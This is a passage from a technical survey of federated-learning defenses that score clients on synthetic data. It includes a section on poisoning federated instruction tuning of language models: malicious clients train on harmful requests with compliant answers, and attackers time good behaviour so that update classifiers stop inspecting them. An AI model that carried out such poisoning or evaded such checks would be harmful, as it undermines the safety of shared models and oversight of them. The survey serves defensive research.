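*FedCFM* (2026) gives an idea of how much communication generators can add, although its application is different: it is a federated system for detecting fake speech. Its classifier has 0.45 million parameters, and its flow-matching generator has 10.03 million. Each client moves 3.58 MB in an ordinary round and 164.1 MB in a round where clients exchange generators, mostly because each of the four clients downloads the other three generators. If a server only collected generators for validation, those downloads would be unnecessary, but each client would still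 upload about 40 MB for the generator and 1.8 MB for the classifier.

*FedCFM* exchanges generators only every tenth round, which brings the average down to 19.6 MB. A validation server could do the same if slightly old data were acceptable for testing models.

### Testing classifiers on generated features

*FedFG* generates a network's internal features instead of images. It splits each client's network into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), and a classifier, which turns those features into class probabilities. The experiments use LeNet-5, with its two convolutional layers as the extractor and its three fully connected layers as the classifier. Each client keeps its extractor and sends in its place a flow-matching generator that imitates the extractor's output for each class.

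To train the generator, the client takes the real features $h_1$ of an image with label $y$ and a random noise vector $h_0$, and picks a point between them at a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out a small optional noise term, that point is

$$h_t = t\,h_1 + (1-t)\,h_0$$

The generator $v$ then learns to predict the direction from noise to features by minimizing

$$\big\| v(h_t, t, y) - (h_1 - h_0) \big\|^2$$

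The server receives a classifier $C_i$ and a generator from each of the $N$ clients. It averages the generators, draws labels uniformly from all classes and generates a synthetic feature vector $\tilde h$ for each label. Drawing labels uniformly gives each class the same weight in the test, however uneven the clients' data are. The server then computes each client's accuracy and its share of the total:

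$$s_i = \Pr\big[\arg\max C_i(\tilde h) = y\big], \qquad a_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

It also measures how much each client's predictions differ from everyone else's. If clients $i$ and $j$ assign probability vectors $p_i$ and $p_j$ to the same features, the Hellinger distance between them is

$$d_H(p_i, p_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\big\|\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p_j}\big\|_2$$

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. A client's outlier score $o_i$ is its average distance from all the other clients. The server rejects a client if $a_i$ is below $1/(2N)$, or if

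$$o_i > \mathrm{median}(o) + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}(o)$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median. It averages the remaining clients with weights proportional to $a_i$.

Here is an example with two classes, five clients and a single synthetic feature vector whose label is class 1.

| Client | Probability of class 1 | Outlier score |
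|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.90 | 0.242 |
| B, honest | 0.85 | 0.203 |
| C, honest | 0.80 | 0.193 |
| D, honest | 0.70 | 0.214 |
| E, malicious | 0.10 | 0.556 |

The distance is 0.05 between A and B and 0.63 between A and E. The median score is 0.214 and the MAD is about 0.022, so the cutoff is about 0.31 and only E fails.

The accuracy test is lenient because it rejects a model only when its share is below $1/(2N)$, which means an accuracy below half the clients' average. If the average is 90%, a model passes at 45%. A model that gets one class in ten completely wrong therefore passes easily, and only the outlier test can catch it. That test compares clients with one another, so like the older defenses it depends on an honest majority. The two tests complement each other when exactly half the clients are malicious. If the clients in each half agree with one another, all outlier scores are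 about the same, and only the accuracy test can tell the halves apart. *FedFG* reports little or no loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with up to 50% malicious clients, under sign flipping and inner product manipulation.

### How well FedFG works

The main experiments had ten clients and ran for 100 rounds, with attacks starting at round 20. The attacks included sign flipping, inner product manipulation, and MPAF, in which fake clients send scaled-up updates that push the global model toward a bad model chosen by the attacker. The table gives test accuracy in percent with 30% malicious clients, in the order sign flipping, inner product manipulation, MPAF. GAN-Filter trains its generator on the server, guided by the global model, as Zafar and colleagues do. "Skewed" means Dirichlet α = 0.5.

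| Defense | MNIST, even split | MNIST, skewed | CIFAR-10, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defense) | 8 / 10 / 10 | 9 / 9 / 10 | 10 / 10 / 11 |
| Median | 82 / 94 / 94 | 38 / 84 / 85 | 28 / 50 / 49 |
| GAN-Filter | 94 / 91 / 4 | 86 / 84 / 7 | 51 / 31 / 11 |
| FedFG | 95 / 95 / 96 | 90 / 90 / 90 | 52 / 56 / 56 |

GAN-Filter collapses under MPAF, which *FedFG* attributes to its dependence on an unpoisoned global model. FedFG avoids this failure.

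Its lead elsewhere is smaller. With 20% malicious clients on skewed MNIST, GAN-Filter reached about 92% under sign flipping and inner product manipulation, and FedFG reached about 90%. Some results also look unstable. On skewed MNIST under inner product manipulation, the median scored 10% when one client in ten was malicious but 84% when three were, so differences of a point or two mean little.

When attacks began in the first round, FedFG kept its accuracy in every MNIST setting tested except skewed data with 30% of clients flipping signs, where it failed. The experiments included no label-flipping or backdoor attacks, so they did not try the outlier test on a model that errs on only one class. *FedFG* also proves that training converges, but the proof assumes that in every round the filter selects exactly the honest clients with high probability, which is what the defense has to achieve.

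### Expanding a small real table

Many federated datasets are tables, with one row per person, rather than images. For these, *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the server collect a small clean sample and generate more rows from it with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that separates how each column is distributed from how the columns depend on one another.

1. For each value $x_d$ in column $d$, find the share of the column that is no larger, $u_d = F_d(x_d)$.
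2. Convert that share into the matching value of a standard normal variable, $z_d = \Phi^{-1}(u_d)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. An income at the 84th percentile becomes about 1.
3. Estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the converted columns. If older people in the sample earn more, age and income have a positive covariance.
4. Draw new rows $\tilde z$ from the normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$.
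5. Convert each entry back, $\tilde x_d = F_d^{-1}(\Phi(\tilde z_d))$. A drawn value of −0.5 for age becomes the age at the 31st percentile of the real sample.

The label and the sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, are both columns in the data, so every synthetic row includes them. The copula needs no neural network and keeps the distribution of each column, but it describes the dependence between two columns with a single number. It therefore can't represent, for example, income rising faster with experience for men than for women, although a fairness test may depend on that difference.

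GuardFed uses the data to score each client twice. For fairness, the server runs the client's model on the rows whose true label is positive and compares the share that the model labels positive in the two groups. The absolute difference is the fairness index, $\mathrm{Fair}_n$. To check that the update helps the model learn, the server trains a reference model on the data and compares the two updates by FLTrust's clipped cosine similarity. The reference training weights each row by

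$$\frac{\Pr(a)\,\Pr(y)}{\Pr(a, y)}$$

for sensitive attribute $a$ and label $y$, which removes the statistical link between group and label. The trust score combines the similarity, $\mathrm{Dev}_n$, with the fairness index:

$$\mathrm{Trust}_n = \mathrm{Dev}_n \cdot e^{-\tau\,\mathrm{Fair}_n}$$

The server averages the updates that score above a fixed threshold. With $\tau = 10$ and a similarity of 0.8, a client with a fairness gap of 0.05 scores 0.49, and one with a gap of 0.3 scores 0.04. Setting $\tau$ too high also penalizes clients with small gaps. At $\tau = 50$, a gap of 0.05 cuts the score by 92%, and in one of Li and colleagues' experiments under attack, the model broke down completely at that setting.

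They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and Adult, a dataset for predicting income. The server held 1% of the original training data and generated synthetic data equal in size to another 4%. In each round it picked 20 of 100 clients, and 20% of the clients were malicious. In the "split" attack, some malicious clients flipped the sensitive attribute in their data and others sent updates built to lower accuracy. The table shows accuracy and the fairness gap under this attack with uneven client data.

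| Defense | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap | Adult accuracy | Adult gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defense) | 54.6% | 0.034 | 78.3% | 0.025 |
| Median | 65.3% | 0.258 | 82.1% | 0.018 |
| FLTrust | 63.2% | 0.217 | 81.7% | 0.220 |
| GuardFed | 65.8% | 0.055 | 82.6% | 0.015 |

FedAvg's small fairness gaps don't show that it is fair, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap at all. Li and colleagues count fairness only when accuracy is above 60% on COMPAS and 80% on Adult. GuardFed has a clear advantage on COMPAS, but on Adult the plain median does almost as well without any data on the server.

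With half the clients malicious, GuardFed's accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points and the gap stayed at or below about 0.08. However, the clients' data were not very uneven. Li and colleagues call α = 5 highly non-IID, but *FedFG* used more uneven splits, with α = 0.5 and 0.2.

No client contributes to the copula, so attackers can't poison it through a client. However, the server again needs a real, clean and representative sample, although a smaller one. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the copula with a GAN or a language model for non-tabular data, but they tested only tabular data.

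### Malicious clients who help train the generator

The most direct evidence of what one malicious client can do to a shared generator comes from medical imaging. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, trained a GAN on skin lesion images across four clients, each with 1,000 images. The clients kept their discriminators, and the server averaged the clients' generators. One client pasted the same 16-by-16-pixel patch of random colors into the corner of all its training images.

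The patch covered 0.39% of each picture but ruined the generator. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, rose from 122 to 394. Jin and Li attribute this to the malicious client's discriminator, which can distinguish real pictures from generated ones by the patch alone. The discriminator's loss falls to almost zero, so the client's generator stops getting useful feedback, and averaging then spreads the damage to all clients.

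The same process gives the malicious client's generator an unusually high loss, which the server can look for. In the detection method, which the journal version calls FedDetect, clients report their generator losses after ten warm-up rounds. The server examines the losses with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of values at random and flags those isolated after few splits. When the forest flags a client for the $c$-th time, the server multiplies that client's weight by $d^c$. With $d = 0.9$, ten flags leave the client with $0.9^{55}$, or 0.3%, of its original weight relative to the others.

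Detection brought the distance back down to 132. Combining detection with a more stable GAN loss on the clients gave 103, which is lower than the original GAN's distance with no attack, probably because of the new loss.

The journal version, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, repeated the experiment with a conditional GAN, adding chest X-rays and patches of up to 64 by 64 pixels. It also tested whether the generated pictures could help train a diagnostic model. A classifier trained on 500 real skin pictures per class reached 73% accuracy. Adding 1,000 pictures per class from the attacked but defended GAN raised that to 80%. When the classifier had more than 200 real pictures per class, adding pictures from the undefended GAN made it worse.

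FedDetect would be hard to apply to FedGuard or FedFG. It assumes that clients follow the training procedure and report their true losses, which Jin and Li think trusted hardware could enforce. Without that enforcement, a malicious client could send any generator and report a normal-looking loss. The method also acts only when it flags fewer than half the clients, so with four clients it can never act against two at once.

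An attacker who wants to fool a validation test has little reason to ruin the generator, because garbled images are easy to notice. Mislabeled images look normal, and testing on them favors models that make the same error. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) derives formulas for how relabeled examples change what a federated conditional GAN learns to generate for each class, with and without extra copies of those examples.

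Suppose ten clients each have 100 pictures of every digit, and two of them relabel their zeros as ones. The pooled data then contain 1,000 real ones and 200 zeros labeled 1. A generator that learned these data perfectly would produce a zero for about 17% of requests for a one. If the two clients include five copies of each relabeled zero, the share rises to 50%.

On a balanced test, an otherwise perfect honest model would now score 98% in the first case and 95% in the second. A model that classifies zeros as ones would score 90% in both, because it still gets every image generated as a zero wrong. The honest model still ranks higher, but in the second case the poisoned generator has halved the difference between honest and malicious clients, and ordinary variation among honest clients could hide the remaining difference.

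The damage a malicious generator can do also depends on how the server combines the generators. FedGuard samples from each client's decoder separately, so a malicious decoder spoils only its own images. FedFG averages the generators' weights before it filters out any clients, so a malicious generator affects every synthetic feature. In FedFG's experiments, malicious clients tampered with their generators as well as their classifiers. Reversing the signs of a generator's update is a weak form of tampering. If three of ten equally weighted clients reverse an update that the other seven share, the average still moves in the right direction, at 40% of the normal speed. FedFG also weights each generator by its client's accuracy score from the previous round, which reduces the influence of clients that scored badly. However, a client that behaves well until it attacks keeps its full weight for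 the first round of the attack.

### What a shared generator reveals

A decoder that produces realistic examples of a client's data necessarily reveals something about those data to the server, an objection that Bellafqira and colleagues raise to FedGuard. The exposure is greater than with a generator trained against the global model, because each decoder comes from one identifiable client. Its output shows what that client's images look like, and the quality of each class suggests which classes the client holds. If a hospital has three patients with a rare condition, its decoder could come close to reproducing their scans.

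Withholding the encoder doesn't solve this, since the decoder generates the images. *DPD-fVAE* (2022) therefore keeps the encoders local and also trains the decoder with differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training that no single example can change the result much. *ALIGN-FL* (Gulati, Groß and Wunder, 2025) protects shared generative components either with differentially private training or by limiting how sharply a decoder's output can change with its input. These methods were not designed to catch poisoning, but a validation server could use them because it needs typical examples of a class, not faithful copies of anyone's records.

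Strong privacy is hard to reach with few clients. *DPD-fVAE* notes that an earlier thesis on conditional autoencoders simulated few clients and used very high privacy budgets, which give weak protection. The thesis argued that more clients would help.

FedFG limits the exposure by sending features instead of images. Two attacks that reconstruct training images from gradients recovered recognizable copies from FedAvg, but their reconstructions from FedFG were close to noise. Differential privacy with strong noise still left faint outlines on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. These tests don't measure what someone could learn by sampling from the generator. Its samples are feature vectors, which mean little without the extractor, but an attacker could train a network to turn them back into data. *FedCFM*, which shares generators of speech features, notes that rebuilding the audio typically takes a dedicated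 inversion or synthesis module. An attack would therefore be harder, but still possible.

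## Data from pretrained image and language models

When clients supply the generator, malicious ones can tamper with it and honest ones may reveal their data through it. A server can avoid both problems by using a generator that someone else has trained on public data. It needs only the class names, which it knows because it chose the model's outputs. It can also produce the whole dataset before the first round, whereas Dou and colleagues can't build theirs until the server has collected global models from several rounds.

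In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026) built a defense using synthetic images from Stable Diffusion. They describe it as the first to use synthetic data as a trusted reference for defending federated learning, although PDGAN used synthetic auditing data years earlier. *SD-CSFL* differs in taking its data from a public text-to-image model with no connection to the clients.

### From class names to labeled images

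SD-CSFL's image pipeline comes from *Multi-Armed Bandit Approach for Optimizing Training on Synthetic Data* (Kerim, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024), where its purpose was to produce training data.

1. The server asks ChatGPT-3.5 for attributes that vary within the task. For birds, these include species, feather colors and surroundings.
2. It picks attributes at random and inserts them into a prompt template. One resulting prompt asks for a parrot with green feathers on a wooden branch in a forest.
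3. Stable Diffusion 2 draws an image for each prompt.
4. The class named in the prompt becomes the image's label.

The prompts also ask for a painterly style, with phrases such as "bold brushstrokes". The paper's main text and Alharbi's (2025) doctoral thesis on the same method, *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, describe the images as deliberately stylized, although the paper's appendix calls them photorealistic. The stated reason for the style is that abstract pictures make tampering easier to notice, because uncertainty on them is stable in honest models but not in malicious ones. In the experiments, however, real photographs worked slightly better.

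The server used 14,523 images for CIFAR-10, or about 1,450 per class, and 20,475 for a dataset of 525 bird species, or an average of 39 per species. FLTrust's default root dataset has 100 examples, which would leave at least 425 of the species without an image. An expert would need a long time to cover every species by hand, whereas a server that generates images only has to run more prompts.

### Scoring clients by their uncertainty

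The server runs each client's model on the synthetic images and averages the entropy of its predictions. If client $i$'s model gives class $c$ a probability of $p_{i,c}(x)$ for image $x$, its score over the synthetic set $D$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left(-\sum_c p_{i,c}(x)\,\ln p_{i,c}(x)\right)$$

To keep common classes from dominating the average, the server samples images with weights inversely proportional to the size of their class.

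Here is an example with three classes (dog, cat and horse) and two images, the first of a dog and the second of a cat.

| Client | Prediction for the dog | Prediction for the cat | Entropies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | 0.39 and 0.90 | 0.65 |
| B, swaps dogs and cats | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.39 and 0.90 | 0.65 |
| C, sends noise | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 1.10 and 1.09 | 1.09 |

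Client C stands out because its score is close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Client B gets both images wrong but is just as confident as A, so it has the same score. The server has labels that would reveal B's errors, but the score doesn't use them.

### Keeping the middle of the range

The acceptance rule keeps clients whose scores lie between two percentiles of that round's scores. With $Q_p$ for the score at percentile $p$ and a parameter δ between 0 and 1, the server accepts client $i$ if

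$$Q_{\delta/2}(s) \;\le\; s_i \;\le\; Q_{1-\delta/2}(s)$$

All the experiments use δ = 0.6, so the server keeps clients whose entropy is between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Using percentiles means that nobody has to choose a fixed entropy threshold, and the limits move as the models become more confident during training. The lower limit also removes suspiciously confident models, which an ordinary entropy filter would keep.

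However, the rule accepts the same number of clients every round. With 30 clients and δ = 0.6, it accepts 12 and rejects 18, so even with no attacker it leaves out more than half of the honest clients. Which 12 it accepts depends on how the malicious clients' scores compare with the honest clients' scores. The next table compares the case where all the malicious clients score higher than the honest ones with the case where half of them score higher and half lower.

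| Malicious clients | Accepted if all score higher | Accepted if half score higher, half lower |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 12 honest | 12 honest |
| 12 of 30 | 9 honest, 3 malicious | 12 honest |
| 18 of 30 | 3 honest, 9 malicious | 12 honest |

When 60% of clients are malicious and they all send unusually uncertain models, three quarters of the accepted models are malicious, which is worse than accepting everyone. With that many malicious clients, the rule works only if some of them send models that are more uncertain than the honest ones and others send models that are less uncertain.

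Alharbi and colleagues overlook this when they explain why the defense catches the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. They argue that the attack makes predictions nearly uniform, so the score approaches its maximum and must exceed the upper limit. But the upper limit is the 70th percentile of the scores. If 40% of clients score near the maximum, the limit is near the maximum too, and some of those clients pass. They also plot this attack's scores on an axis that ends at about 0.7, well below the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. They concede that clients using inner product manipulation often score within the accepted range.

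Their detection figures are hard to reconcile with the rule. With 40% of clients malicious and α = 0.9, they report a true positive rate of 75% at δ = 0.25 and 100% at δ = 0.6. At δ = 0.25 the server rejects only 8 of 30 clients, so it can't catch more than 8 of the 12 malicious ones, or 67%. The experiment behind the 75% must have differed from the published description. The 100% is possible only if at least three malicious clients scored below the accepted range.

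### What happens to rejected clients

Most defenses leave a rejected update out of the average but still send that client the new global model. In SD-CSFL, the server sends the new model only to clients whose updates it accepted. Rejected clients continue training the models they already have, and receive the global model again once their scores return to the accepted range. This keeps attackers from tuning their next update to the current global model.

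However, if rejected clients receive nothing, attackers know they have been caught and honest clients fall behind. The second version of the defense therefore sends rejected clients the global model with random noise added at a scale of 0.0001. Honest clients can then keep up, and attackers can't easily tell that the server has flagged them. But most weights in a trained network are far larger than this noise, so it hides very little of the model. The noise also made the results fluctuate somewhat more from round to round.

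### Results against gradient manipulation

Alharbi and colleagues ran experiments with 30 clients, of which 20, 40 or 60% were malicious, and divided the data at α = 0.9. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and a pretrained ResNet-50 on the bird photographs for 50 rounds, and repeated each run five times.

They compared SD-CSFL with FedAvg and with ten defenses:

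- The coordinate-wise median, MultiKrum and centered clipping (which limits how far an update can move the model) are standard robust aggregation rules.
- RFCL and FLAME cluster the updates and discard the outliers.
- RKD, FedDF, FedBE and FedRAD use distillation, in which the global model learns to imitate the predictions of the clients' models.
- RLR adjusts the learning rate to limit the influence of attackers.

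On the bird dataset they left out several of these because they were unstable even without an attack.

SD-CSFL kept higher accuracy than the other methods under both the inner product manipulation and "a little is enough" attacks, and it stayed ahead as the share of malicious clients grew. The size of its lead is less clear because the accuracies appear only as curves. The paper's abstract reports up to 35% higher detection of gradient manipulation, while Alharbi gives the same 35% as a gain in accuracy. When the data was more uneven (α = 0.5), the defense still worked against "a little is enough" but lost some accuracy.

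The attacks may also have been weaker than their names suggest. The original inner product manipulation reverses the true gradient. For gradient $g$ and weights $w$, the version in Alharbi and colleagues' appendix is

$$\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g \odot w)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, depending on whether the gradient and the weight have the same sign. This pushes some weights in the harmful direction and others in the helpful one, so the results may not carry over to the original attack.

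The "A little is enough" attack requires an estimate of how much honest updates vary. In the appendix, the attacker computes this from honest clients' updates, but Alharbi assumes that attackers work independently and don't know those updates. Attackers who cooperate could estimate the variation from their own clean data and all send the same update.

The baselines leave out the most relevant competitors, FLTrust and the earlier defenses that generate their validation data, such as FedGuard. The experiments therefore show that SD-CSFL can beat methods that mostly compare updates or combine predictions, but they don't show that prompting is a better way to get validation data than training a generator.

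### Nineteen seconds a round

SD-CSFL took 19.45 seconds per round, compared with 37.06 for FLAME, 42.03 for RKD, 141.71 for FedDF, 2.75 for RFCL and 0.02 for RLR. Its time includes scoring and filtering but not generating the images. The server generates them once, before training starts, whereas in Zafar and colleagues' method it does so every round.

Running the clients' models presumably takes most of the time. If the server uses the full CIFAR-10 set, 30 clients require about 436,000 predictions per round. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of clients and the number of images, and Alharbi lists it as a possible obstacle for systems with very many clients. A smaller set would require less computation, but the experiments don't test how many images the score needs.

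### When the picture doesn't match the prompt

The pipeline Kerim and colleagues describe doesn't check whether each image matches its prompt. SD-CSFL can tolerate some errors because its score doesn't use the labels, so a mislabeled image only slightly disturbs the balance between classes. The errors matter more for scoring rules that use labels.

Class names are one source of errors. A prompt for a "crane" could produce a bird or a machine. Even a clear name may not match the dataset's definition. CIFAR-10's truck class, for example, contains only large trucks, but a prompt for a truck may well produce a pickup. A public image model also cannot interpret some names, such as a hospital's internal diagnosis codes.

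Closely related classes are harder still. Stable Diffusion may draw a convincing bird of the wrong species, especially if the requested species is rare in its training data. Random attributes can make this worse. If the server picks feather colors without regard to species, it may ask for a combination that doesn't exist, and color often distinguishes one species from another.

An image can also contain several objects. If a picture labeled "horse" includes a dog, a client's model that answers "dog" is counted as wrong, even though the answer is reasonable. Kerim and colleagues' template for traffic scenes specifies "a single car", which helps, but image models don't always follow such instructions.

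How much these errors matter depends on how the server uses the labels. Suppose 20 of the 39 pictures labeled as one species actually show a similar one. A perfect honest model is marked wrong on those 20, which lowers its accuracy over the whole set of 20,475 pictures by only 0.1 percentage points. But if the server checks each species separately, the honest model scores 49% on the mislabeled species, and a malicious model that always mistakes the similar species for it scores 100%.

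There is little evidence of how common such errors are. Kerim and colleagues trained six kinds of network from scratch on their synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy, summarized over training sets of different sizes, was 10 to 12% with stylized images and 10 to 18% with photorealistic ones, compared with 42 to 89% with real photographs and the 10% expected from guessing. They attribute the poor results to the difference between synthetic and real images, but wrong labels would have a similar effect, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

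Kerim and colleagues also developed a score for selecting the most useful images, but it compares each one with real images, including those of the same class, so a server that knows only the class names can't compute it. The server could instead discard images that an independent pretrained classifier assigns to a different class from the one in the prompt, if such a classifier exists for its classes. Otherwise a person has to check the images, which takes an expert when the classes are 525 bird species.

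### Rendered letters and other substitutes

For some tasks, the server can avoid label errors by drawing the examples with an ordinary program. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, did this for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. They rendered each of 45 characters in a cursive font at five angles and four sizes, which gave 20 images per class and 900 in total. However, many EMNIST classes include both upper-case and lower-case letters, and the server drew only one of the two.

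One of their filters uses these images to estimate how much each client's update $\Delta_i$ would reduce the server's loss $f_0$, with a penalty for large updates:

$$-\langle \Delta_i, \nabla f_0(w)\rangle - \rho\,\|\Delta_i\|^2$$

The server rejects a fixed share of clients, those with the lowest scores, then combines the rest using a geometric median and limits the size of the result. It then trains the global model on its own images for a few steps. This improved accuracy considerably under a mix of sign flipping and label flipping, in some cases with more than half the clients malicious. Because the server also learns from its data, the improvement can't all be credited to better filtering.

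SD-CSFL seems to be the only published defense against malicious clients that scores them on images from a diffusion model. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* also tried Stable Diffusion images for validation, but to find clients with badly labeled data.

Most other federated systems that use pretrained generators add the generated images to the training data. In *Synthetic Data Aided Federated Learning Using Foundation Models* (2024), five pretrained diffusion models produce differentially private images in the CIFAR-10 classes, and each client shares images for at most half of its classes to supplement the training data. In *DART* (2025), the server trains on images from BigGAN, a GAN that generates images by class, to make the global model more robust to blurred or otherwise corrupted inputs. Neither system uses the images to decide which clients to trust.

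Data that are nearly useless for training may still be adequate for validation, because a model learns directly from its training images, whereas validation images affect it only through the choice of clients. For example, networks trained on images like the stylized pictures barely beat guessing, but SD-CSFL could still use such images to filter clients.

### Federated language models

Several organizations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on their own instructions and responses. A server could use another language model to generate test questions and score each client's model on its answers, but no published defense appears to do this. The closest work uses generated text to repair the global model after the server merges the clients' updates.

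Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, first showed that malicious clients can easily make a model trained by federated instruction tuning unsafe. The attackers train on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, taken from public datasets or written by a language model. The attack reduced the model's safety rate by as much as 70%, and six older defenses recovered at most 4 percentage points. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients send similar updates because both teach the model to answer directly and in detail.

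Their defense repairs the merged model instead of trying to identify the attackers. The server has a language model write both harmful and ordinary requests. The same model then answers them, and the server reminds it which requests are unsafe so that it responds to those harmlessly. Finally, the server fine-tunes the merged model on these requests and answers for a few steps. This raised safety by up to 69 percentage points, in some cases above the level of a model trained without attackers. The server can generate the data with an outside language model or with the merged model itself, but the attackers may have damaged the merged model.

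The same requests could serve as a validation set. The server would give each client's model the harmful ones and measure how often the model refuses. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of older defenses to the similarity of the updates, but models with similar weights can still answer differently. However, the server would have to generate text with every client's model, and an honest client whose data contain no refusals might also fail the test.

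Other defenses for language models examine the updates without any validation text. *FedLNS* (2026) uses only changes to the model's normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and compares them with earlier clients' changes. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier in advance on examples of honest and malicious updates. These updates change LoRA matrices, small add-ons that clients train instead of the full model, and the classifier needs only those in the first layer.

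In one Safe-FedLLM experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, making 30% of the clients malicious lowered a safety score from 75.8 to 14.8. The best of seven older defenses reached 20.6, and the three versions of Safe-FedLLM reached between 66.0 and 77.1. The classifier becomes less reliable as training changes the model, so two versions fix each client's weight after the early rounds. An attacker that behaves well until then keeps its influence. The third version, which scored highest in this experiment, has each client train a separate copy of the LoRA matrices only for inspection. A malicious client could train that copy on harmless data and still send a poisoned update.

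## How realistic and how balanced the generated data are

Whichever generator a server uses, it has to determine whether the artificial examples make a good test. Asking whether they are realistic could mean asking about any of four different properties.

Suppose a server requests pictures of trucks for CIFAR-10. The pictures look plausible if they resemble photographs. They are correctly labeled if each one shows a truck under CIFAR-10's definition, which excludes pickups. They are varied if they cover the range of trucks, angles and backgrounds in the clients' photos. Testing models on them gives the same ranking as real data if the models that do better on real photos also do better on the generated ones.

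A set of images can have some of these properties without the others. A realistic picture of a pickup can have the wrong label. A thousand near-copies of one fire engine can be realistic and correctly labeled but lack variety. The images that Zafar and colleagues generate from the global model need not resemble real objects to help separate honest models from badly damaged ones.

### Measuring the four properties

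The usual measure of appearance is the Fréchet inception distance. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features. If the features of the real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated images have mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, the distance is

$$\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

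With a single feature, the distance reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator whose images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 has a distance of 0.25, because its images are slightly off, though as varied as the real ones. A generator whose images have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 has the same distance, because its images are typical but only half as varied. The distance also ignores labels, so swapping the labels of all the cats and dogs would leave it unchanged.

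Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) uses two related measures, density and coverage. Both use a small neighborhood around each real image in feature space. Density counts how many generated images fall inside these neighborhoods, and coverage is the share of neighborhoods that contain at least one. If there are four real truck images and a generator makes 100 images that all resemble the first one, precision is 100% but coverage is 25%.

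Label accuracy is harder to measure automatically. Scores such as CLIPScore estimate how well a picture matches its prompt, but a picture of a pickup matches the word "truck" even if the dataset's truck class excludes pickups. Someone who knows the dataset's definitions, or a classifier trained on data labeled according to them, has to check the labels.

Researchers often measure how useful synthetic data are by training a classifier on them and testing it on real data. A low score can result from wrong labels, a lack of variety or unnatural textures, and the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause. A server that scores clients does the reverse, using synthetic data to test models trained on real data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues point out that a model may do much better in this direction, which would mean that the synthetic classes form neat clusters without the difficult cases near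 real class boundaries. Honest clients would pass such a test easily, but so would a client with a slightly poisoned model.

The most direct way to find out whether synthetic data rank models correctly is to score the same models on both kinds of data and compare the rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

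It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

### Which property a scoring rule needs

A server that filters clients only needs the malicious ones to score worse than the honest ones, even if it ranks the honest ones incorrectly. Suppose a round has nine honest clients and one malicious client, whose model is the worst of the ten on real data. Two synthetic test sets rank the ten models differently.

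| Synthetic test set | Rank of the malicious client | Rank correlation with real data | Honest clients ranked above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the honest clients in order | 5th | 0.82 | 4 of 9 |
| Reverses the order of the honest clients | 10th | −0.45 | 9 of 9 |

Although the first set has the better rank correlation, the server couldn't use it to catch the attacker. It could use the second set to filter the clients perfectly, even though that set would be a very poor guide to the best honest model. Filtering therefore depends on the share of honest clients that score better than a malicious one, shown in the last column. Measuring this share requires both poisoned and honest models, but studies of synthetic test sets normally include only ordinary models. Their rank correlations are useful evidence, but they don't settle whether a set would work as a filter.

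Only some scores use labels, and defenses also differ in how closely synthetic data must match real data. A fixed threshold requires honest models to score about as well on synthetic data as on real data, whereas a threshold based on the round's scores can adjust when every client scores lower. FLTrust has the strictest requirement because the server trains on its dataset, and this training must move the model in roughly the same direction as training on the clients' data. Results from training on synthetic data are therefore more relevant to FLTrust than to a defense that only runs the clients' models.

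None of these rules requires the generated images to look realistic. A realistic look helps only to the extent that models react to them as they do to real images.

### Newer image generators look better but train worse classifiers

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested whether newer generators produce better data, using thirteen openly available text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image and Lumina 2.0. They used each model to generate 500 pictures for each of 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They then trained classifiers only on the generated pictures and tested them on real photographs.

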